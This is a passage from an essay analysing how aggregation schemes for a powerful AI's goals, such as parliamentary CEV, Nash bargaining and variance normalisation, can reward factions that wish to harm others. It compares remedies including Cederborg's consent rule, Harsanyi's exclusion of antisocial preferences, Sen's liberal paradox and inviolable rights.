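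A designer might respond by ignoring the most stubborn objectors. Economists do something like this when they call a policy good for everyone, even though some people would be sorry to see heretics prosper. Cederborg expects that the outcome would then suit people who are only just willing to accept a bribe, because they could ask for the most. Their demands might concern how other people live, as well as resources.

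### Adding up normalised utilities

A designer could also replace voting and bargaining by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that a scale based on variance, a measure of how widely a person's ratings spread around their average, most plausibly gives every person or theory "equal say". The designer records how each person rates the available options. From each rating he subtracts that person's average, then divides by the standard deviation of their ratings, which is the square root of the variance. The option with the highest total wins.

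*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* tests this on Bob, who wants exactly one option and considers all the others equally bad. If he rates his option 1 and the rest 0, his average is 1/N and his standard deviation is √(N − 1)/N. After rescaling, his favourite scores

(1 − 1/N) ÷ (√(N − 1)/N) = √(N − 1)

or roughly the square root of the number of options. Most people's ratings are much less lopsided, because there are many outcomes they would like nearly as much as their favourite and many nearly as bad as the worst. If a person's ratings are spread evenly from worst to best, the best scores about 1.73 and the worst about −1.73, a difference of 3.46.

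Bob therefore outvotes M such people, all of whom rank his option last, once the number of options, N, is greater than about 12M².

| People who rank Bob's option last | Options needed for Bob to win |
|---|---|
| 9 | About 970 |
| 99 | About 118,000 |
| 8 billion | About 8 × 10²⁰ |

The last figure may be reachable, because the options here are all the things a powerful AI could do, including all the successors it could build. Cederborg mentions designs that give each person's delegate between 0 and 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates produces about 10⁴⁰ designs. Bob's preferences could also be less strange. If he rejects every outcome unless seventy independent yes-or-no details are all as he wants them, only about one outcome in 10²¹ satisfies him, which is enough for him to outvote humanity.

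When one person weighs moral theories, she usually considers only a few actions, so the problem hardly arises. Even with twelve actions, a theory like Bob scores its favourite at about 3.3, only slightly more than twice the score an ordinary theory gives its own favourite.

Bob might want something harmless, and Cederborg says it is hard to predict what such an unusual person would ask for. Most punishers are not like him, because they want a group to suffer and don't mind how the AI arranges everything else. Even so, this method suits them. In Case 1 there are ten motions with two options each, so there are 1,024 possible packages, and the group suffers in half of them. For each of the ten punitive delegates, the difference between suffering and no suffering is 2 standard deviations. For each of the ninety it is

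2c/√(9 + c²)

where c is how much they care about punishment compared with another motion. The faction wins if c is below about 0.34. As in the earlier example with ten points per delegate, it wins without trading because it concentrates its influence on one motion.

The result also depends on how the designer divides outcomes into options. If a motion offers only "spare the group" and "make it suffer", both sides' ratings have the same spread, and ninety delegates easily outvote ten. Now divide "spare the group" into 999 versions that differ in how the AI arranges the rest of society. The ten are indifferent among all 999, while the ninety agree on a ranking, evenly spread from best to worst, with the punishment at the bottom. The punishment now wins with a total score of about 160, against about 155 for the best of the 999 versions, because the designer described the alternative in more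 detail. An AI could vary an outcome endlessly in minor ways, so the designer has no natural list of options to start from.

One of the methods in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* avoids this by giving everyone the same distance between their best and worst options. Duplicates don't change that distance, and Bob's single favourite counts for no more than anyone else's. But the same change makes it easier for a faction that cares about only one motion, such as an ordinary punitive faction, to win. In Case 1 the ten would win until c reached about 1.1, compared with 0.34 under variance normalisation. The 1.1 threshold is the same as with ten points per delegate.

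### How the repairs compare

The last column assumes ten punitive delegates in a parliament of 100 and uses the same figures as the examples above.

| Repair | Trade across motions | Bargain within a motion | Main cost | What ten punishers can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open majority rule | Closed if the ninety are united, open if they are evenly divided | The same | A 51% majority can do anything to the rest | Nothing from a united ninety; the punishment, if one of two equal blocs sells |
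| Ban on all deals | Closed | Closed | Stakes no longer count | Nothing under plurality voting; a 10% chance under a real lottery |
| Nash solution, lottery as fallback | Open | Open | The fear of hell still drives the bargain | A harm of 18, where 1 cancels a good future |
| Nash solution, inaction as fallback | Open if the group is not a party | Mostly closed if the victims are parties | Every party has a veto | A harm of 0.05, or about 0.3 if they resent an unpunished future |
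| Dividing resources | Replaced by contracts | Open, as payment for restraint | Hurting a small group is cheap | 10% of resources to spend on harm, or 40% for not doing so |
| Only changes that leave nobody worse off | Closed if the group counts | Closed | One objector can block everything | Probably a deadlock |
| Variance normalisation | Not needed | Not needed | The result depends on how the designer lists the options | The punishment, if the ninety care about a third as much about it as about another motion, or less |

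## Excluding preferences for harming others

A designer who changes the voting rule or the fallback still counts the wish to punish but tries to stop it from winning. The designer could instead ignore the wish, forbid the outcomes that would satisfy it, or keep the people who hold it out of the parliament.

### A rule that asks the person concerned

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes ignoring the wish to harm others. He looks at parliamentary CEV from the position of Steve, an ordinary person with one vote among billions. The AI will adopt preferences about Steve, and other people's votes will decide which ones. Under Cederborg's rule, the AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. The same applies to everyone else whose wishes the AI follows.

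Cederborg uses the rule to point to a large family of designs. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he argues that giving each person this kind of influence is necessary for a safe design, but he doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

The rule takes effect before any bargaining. The 1% who want to hurt all heretics don't want this out of concern for the heretics, and the heretics wouldn't approve of it, so the fanatics' delegates no longer represent that wish. These delegates still pursue whatever else the fanatics want, but they have no reason to vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics no longer have to fear hell. If the worst the fanatics could now do is take everything for some harmless purpose, the other 99% would give up at most 1% of the future to prevent it, whereas without the rule they might have given up all of it.

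Trade across motions fails for the same reason. In Case 1, the ten punitive delegates no longer have a stake in the punishment motion, so they use their votes on the other motions, such as those on resources and animals. The other ninety delegates mildly prefer that the group be left alone. That preference still counts because it expresses concern for the group, so the motion fails by 90 votes to none.

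The rule also works when the faction that wants to harm others is a majority. In the 51% case, it ignores the majority's mild wish to hurt everyone else, so the majority counts as indifferent. The 49% then get their way even if the parliament picks the option with the most votes.

A designer has to apply the rule to every wish at once. If heretics decided whether to approve of the lesser punishment while the wish for the maximum still counted, they might well approve, which would restore the original bargain.

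As Cederborg words it, the rule protects only the people whose wishes the AI follows, who may not include the targeted group in the opening case. But a designer could extend the protection to people and animals without votes, since the AI can check whether a wish about them expresses concern for their well-being even if they have no delegate.

### Where the rule needs interpretation

A father wants to stop his two-year-old from running into the road. The child disapproves, but the father's wish expresses concern for him, so it counts. But an inquisitor may also be concerned for the heretic he tortures, if he believes that pain in this life will save the man from hell. Full information would remove the inquisitor's wish if there is no hell. It might not remove the wish of someone who thinks that suffering improves a wicked person's character, and that a better character is the most important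 part of well-being.

Cederborg gives a milder example of the same problem. Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. Cederborg says that an AI which gives people influence over preferences about them would leave Dave alone. But if the others want him to change for the sake of his joints, the 2023 wording seems to let their wish count. A stricter version would drop the exception for concern and allow only what the person would approve of if he were fully informed and mature. The father could still hold on to his child, because the child would approve once he understood traffic, but the inquisitor could act only if the heretic would approve when well informed.

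Under this rule, the AI could still confine a murderer, whether or not he approves, because his neighbours' wish to be safe is a preference about themselves. It would have no reason to make his confinement more unpleasant than safety required. The rule excludes a widow's wish that her husband's killer suffer after he is no longer a danger to anyone. Even that wish could count if the killer, on reflection, came to think he deserved to suffer.

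Suppose a woman wants her former husband to stay out of her house, and he objects. Her wish is about him but doesn't come from concern for him, so an AI that applied the rule literally would ignore it. A sensible designer would treat her wish as being about her own home, but this requires a view about which matters are hers to decide and which are his. The rule has to protect her house from Steve's wishes as well as protecting his body from other people's.

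People who don't exist yet can't approve of anything. A sadist might ask the AI to create new minds and torture them, and if the rule covers only living people, his wish would still count. Considering what the new minds would approve of doesn't help much, because he could ask for minds that approve of their own torture. The designer could fix this by counting a wish about future people only if it expresses concern for them. That wouldn't settle disputes such as the one between Jane's two theories about creating happy people, because supporters of both theories claim to be concerned for whoever might be born.

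Some preferences harm people without being about anyone. Suppose 1% of the population want to hear one extremely loud hymn everywhere, forever. They bear no malice and would be glad if everyone else enjoyed it, but for the other 99% it would be a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. Under the lottery, the 99% would again prefer to give up everything. Yudkowsky would count these people as spoilants too, but the consent rule does not address them.

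A faction might try to pass off its wish as one of this kind by saying it only wants a just world, or the rule of God's law. One test is to compare two futures that differ only in whether Steve suffers. The hymn lovers don't care which they get, apart from any sympathy for Steve. If the faction prefers the future in which he suffers, its wish is partly about him, and the AI should ignore that part.

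### Older arguments for leaving preferences out

Philosophers and economists had faced the same problem in utilitarianism. Someone who judges outcomes only by how well they satisfy people's preferences has to count every preference, including cruel ones. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, complains that such a person cannot distinguish between the satisfaction a starving man gets from food and the satisfaction he gets from indulging his sadism. "Laundering" means removing cruel preferences before adding up the rest.

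The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences for harming others. He held that we judge a society morally by asking how we would like to live in it with an equal chance of being anyone there. We would then favour whatever gives people the highest average satisfaction. This reasoning can justify ordinary punishment. Suppose that ten people in a town of 1,000 will be murdered if killers go free, while the threat of prison would reduce this to two murders and two prisoners. The chance of ending up dead or in prison falls from 1% to 0.4%. But the same reasoning can also justify torture as entertainment. If a million spectators each gain 0.001 from watching a torture in which the victim loses 100, total satisfaction goes up by 900.

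Harsanyi avoided this result by excluding antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He had already replaced people's actual preferences with those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible, which is close to what CEV does. He excluded antisocial preferences even if they survived this reflection. He argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. In his view, the sadist still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

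This is a good argument for someone who agrees that morality rests on goodwill. In a moral parliament, however, goodwill isn't a requirement for getting a seat, since theories get seats because somebody gives them credence and people get seats because they are people.

Excluding hostile preferences but keeping kind ones may also seem one-sided. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued against Harsanyi that social evaluation should ignore both malice and altruism, at least where they go beyond any effect on a person's own feelings. This seems to allow a sadist's pleasure to count as part of his welfare, and such pleasure is a large part of what Harsanyi wanted to exclude.

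Ronald Dworkin proposed a different exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He wanted to ignore external preferences to avoid double counting. Suppose Anna and Ben both want the last dose of a medicine, and three of Anna's friends want her to have it. If everyone's preference counts, four preferences favor Anna and one favors Ben, although their own needs may be equal. Anna gets more consideration because others like her. It would be just as unfair to Ben if three enemies wanted him to go without the medicine and their preferences counted.

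Dworkin's exclusion would hurt a targeted group without delegates in a different way. In Case 1, neither the ten punishers' wish nor the ninety's wish that the group be left alone would count, so the motion would get no votes on either side. If a motion on resources happened to starve the group, nobody could object. The vegans in Arbital's example would likewise lose their influence over the treatment of animals.

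Without Cederborg's exception for concern, a parliament of moral theories would have hardly anything left to consider. Most moral theories consist largely of views about how people should treat one another, so a utilitarian delegate could express views only about the person he advises. The exception is therefore worth having despite the problems it causes.

Hostility can also shape preferences about one's own life. A racist may say only that he wants to live on a street where all his neighbours are white. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) lists personal preferences based on external ones under a separate heading. A fanatic could similarly want the personal experience of watching heretics burn. Comparing two futures helps here too, provided the designer asks about real heretics. If a convincing film would satisfy the fanatic, he can have it without hurting anyone.

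### When rights conflict with what everyone wants

The examples of Dave's knuckles and the woman's house both suggest that each person should have the final say on some matters. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that giving people even a tiny amount of this control can conflict with unanimous preference. His abstract gives the example that you should be able to choose whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community is nosy enough to want you on your back.

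Sen's best-known illustration involves two men, usually called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads the book | 2nd | 1st |
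| Lewd reads the book | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

If Prude has the right to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. If Lewd has the same right, Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so each outcome loses to another. Sen's theorem is that any rule that accepts every possible set of preferences, follows unanimous ones, and gives even two people a single decision each will sometimes produce this kind of circle. An essay on Econlib treats the example as an attack on the foundations of classical liberalism.

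The theorem matters for punishment because hatred easily produces such preferences. Suppose a Montague and a Capulet would each lose 1 from being whipped and gain 2 from seeing the other whipped. If each has the right to decide whether he himself is whipped, both refuse and score 0. If the AI whips both, each scores 1, so their rights prevent an outcome they both prefer.

A common reply is that people may trade their rights. Prude can promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and the Montague can accept the whip if the Capulet does too. Other liberals deny that there is a contradiction, because a right is permission to act and not a power to rank outcomes for society. Each man uses his permission, and sometimes both end up with an outcome they like less.

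Cederborg's rule fits the first reply quite well. The rule initially ignores what the Montague and the Capulet want for each other. Each may then approve of the other's wish on condition that his own counts too, so the whipping can still go ahead if both agree. Nobody may trade away another person's safety without permission, so in the deal with the converts, the mild heretics would have needed the severe heretics' approval.

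Trading rights is more worrying when one side is desperate. If a faction controls the only supply of a medicine that a heretic's daughter needs, he might sincerely approve of almost anything in exchange for it. A designer could guarantee everyone the necessities of life before asking what they approve of, or make some rights impossible to sell. It might be reasonable to let people sell a right against being whipped, but it is harder to justify letting anyone sell a right against endless torture, since he could never back out.

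Ignoring intrusive preferences is one way to escape Sen's result, because the result assumes that every possible set of preferences must be accommodated. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that such escapes are harder under the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with him at will, whether or not anyone wants to. By that standard, a heretic is unsafe as long as a vote could make the AI act on the fanatics' preferences, even if the AI ignores them now.

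### Rights that no motion may override

A designer could provide this security directly by listing a few things that no motion may cause, such as torture or the destruction of someone's mind. These limits apply to outcomes, so nobody has to work out what a preference is about or what motive lies behind it. They would rule out both the unbearable hymn and the deliberate hell. They would also protect people without delegates, if the list covers them.

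The limits would have to be quite strict. If rights prevent any harm worse than a certain level, that level sets H in the earlier formula p(1 + H), and so determines the most a faction can obtain.

| Worst outcome the rights allow, where a good future is worth 1 | Most that 1% of the delegates could obtain | Most that 10% could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as having nothing) | 1% of the future | 10% |
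| −1 | 2% | 20% |
| −5 | 6% | 60% |
| −9 | 10% | 100% |

A ban on torture that still allowed lifelong misery at −9 would therefore protect people fairly well from a faction of 1%, but not from one of 10%.

Delegates could also keep trading votes across motions within the limits. In Case 1, the ten delegates could no longer trade votes for the group's torture, so they would trade for the harshest treatment that remained legal, perhaps poverty or exile. Rights reduce how much the group can lose, but they don't make its defeat less likely. If delegates can vote to amend the list, the faction can trade for the votes to do that too.

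Cederborg doubts that limits alone would protect Steve, because a clever AI that wants to hurt him would be good at getting round them. A designer who bans every torture known today might overlook one that nobody has imagined. This is a strong reason to care about what the AI wants as well as what it is allowed to do. The consent rule misses unintended harm, so each measure catches cases that the other doesn't.

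Having too many rights can also do damage. In the trolley case, a right not to be pushed means that two strangers die. If everyone had a right against any loss, no motion could pass, which is the same deadlock that arises when nobody may end up worse off. A short list of protections against extreme harm avoids most of these problems, since an AI with plenty of resources should rarely need to torture one person to help another.

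### Denying seats to fanatics

One commenter on Cederborg's post asked why the designer shouldn't simply exclude the fanatics. The commenter thought their preferences were objectively bad and unpopular enough that excluding them would be acceptable. If the 1% had no votes, the heretics would not expect them to create a hell, so they would concede nothing to avoid one.

The designer would then have to decide who is a fanatic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanaticism as a continuum with several dimensions, including certainty, hatred of outsiders and willingness to use violence. It suggests that a mild form may be part of human nature and that many fanatics could reform. It also distinguishes fanaticism from strong moral conviction, citing Martin Luther King Jr. as someone who had strong convictions but was not a fanatic. Many of his opponents would not have made that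 distinction. If the test were the wish to create an eternal hell, the designer might have to exclude more than a tenth of humanity.

Outward behaviour would be a poor guide to who wants to harm others. Cederborg imagines two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who say the same things in public. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff cares mainly about moral purity and assumes that people eat meat because they don't know enough about factory farms. When he learns that most would keep eating it even if they were fully informed and had reflected on it, he decides that they deserve to suffer. A superintelligence might be able to tell the two apart, but a committee drawing up a list of people to exclude could not.

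Excluding the delegates with the most harmful preferences doesn't change the rule that rewards such preferences, as Cederborg also pointed out in reply to the comment. Suppose the designer removes the 1% who want the worst hell, and 0.5% of the remaining delegates want something only 20 times as bad as a good future is good. That 0.5% could still obtain up to 0.005 × 21, or 10.5%, of the future, which is 21 times their share of the seats.

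Excluding people from the parliament would put them in danger. Suppose the designer removes ten fanatics from a parliament of 100, and nine of the remaining ninety delegates believe that fanatics deserve to suffer and care about little else. A tenth of the delegates now want to hurt a group that has no seats, as in the opening case. Harsanyi's version is safer because the fanatic keeps his seat and can vote on everything except the matter on which he wants to hurt people.

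### Whether a neutral parliament may do this

Excluding preferences for harming others makes it harder to get everyone to accept a common procedure. Someone who believes that justice requires punishing unbelievers will be reluctant to join a parliament that has already excluded that preference. The reader who wanted to leave the fanatics out also saw this problem, and warned that people might go to war over what the AI should aim at.

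A believer who wants others punished has more reason to accept the consent rule if others want to punish him. Suppose two rival creeds each have 10% of the delegates, and each wants the other's members in hell. A believer values his enemies' suffering at 5 and his own at −100. Under the lottery, he expects 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.5. Under the consent rule he expects 0, so he should accept it. As in disarmament, each creed gives up its chance to harm the other because the other does the same. A creed without dangerous rivals gets no such benefit and might well refuse.

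Cederborg answers the complaint about neutrality by arguing that humanity has no neutral will for the rule to distort, because every way of combining billions of people's wishes produces a different result. He does not claim that the parliament's bad outcomes are objectively bad, and he admits that someone who hates all humans would see nothing wrong with them. He addresses his argument to an ordinary person like Steve, who has good reason to oppose an AI that adopts preferences about him without giving him a say.

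This is a fairly good answer when delegates represent people, because people deciding whether to hand the world to an AI may reasonably ask for protection. It is much weaker in Bostrom's parliament, where delegates represent moral theories. The judge with 20% credence in retributivism is weighing a one in five chance that the burglar deserves to suffer, not negotiating with other people. If her parliament ignores this chance, she acts as though it were zero, even though the parliament was meant partly to stop less favoured theories from being disregarded.

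### The retributivist's reply

A retributivist can add that Harsanyi's list doesn't describe him. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite from what economists call altruistic punishment, in which someone punishes a person who has broken a social norm. Economists study spite with games in which a player may burn another player's money at some cost to himself. The retributivist may take no pleasure in punishment, and may believe that he would deserve it himself if he committed the same crime. He is making a claim about justice, and if the parliament counts concern for people's well-being, he may ask why it should not count concern for what they deserve. Hegel went further and thought that punishment honours the criminal as a rational being responsible for what he did.

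The reply succeeds against any exclusion based on motive, but it has less force against one based on consent, because Steve's suffering is just as hard to bear when the person who wants it has a moral theory. A vegan's wish to ban meat and a believer's wish to make everyone pray are also moral claims. Cederborg's rule gives neither of them control over Steve unless Steve approves or the wish expresses concern for him. The vegan's concern for animals still counts if the rule protects them, so retributivists lose more than most, though the rule restrains other people too.

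A retributivist might reasonably propose, as a compromise, counting wishes for punishment only when the punishment is proportionate. This would exclude the worst outcomes. Cederborg's lesser punishment adds up to 10^30 years of torture on account of each heretic. A tyrant who killed ten million people, each with fifty years left to live, destroyed 500 million years of life. Even if he deserved a year of torture for every year he took, the lesser punishment would be about 2 × 10^21 times too long. Most retributivists would also refuse to punish the minds that the AI creates to suffer on the heretic's account, because those minds have done nothing wrong.

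People judge the seriousness of a crime differently. Some Christian theologians have argued that a sin against an infinitely great God deserves infinite punishment, so a believer could accept proportionality and still want hell. Courts that had people burned alive presumably thought the sentence fitted the offence. Proportionality requires murder to be punished more severely than theft, but it doesn't determine how severe the whole scale should be. The designer would have to set a maximum punishment, and protection from anything harsher would be another right that no motion may override.

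A maximum of twenty years in prison, for example, would give retributivists much of what they want in ordinary criminal cases and would keep the AI from building a hell. It would give less protection to the apostates in the opening case. The faction considers apostasy one of the gravest crimes, so it could seek the full twenty years, and the indifferent delegates might sell their votes more readily for prison than for torture. To prevent this, the designer would have to decide that leaving a religion is not a crime. Under the consent rule, the designer would not have to decide this, because the apostates would approve of neither prison nor torture.
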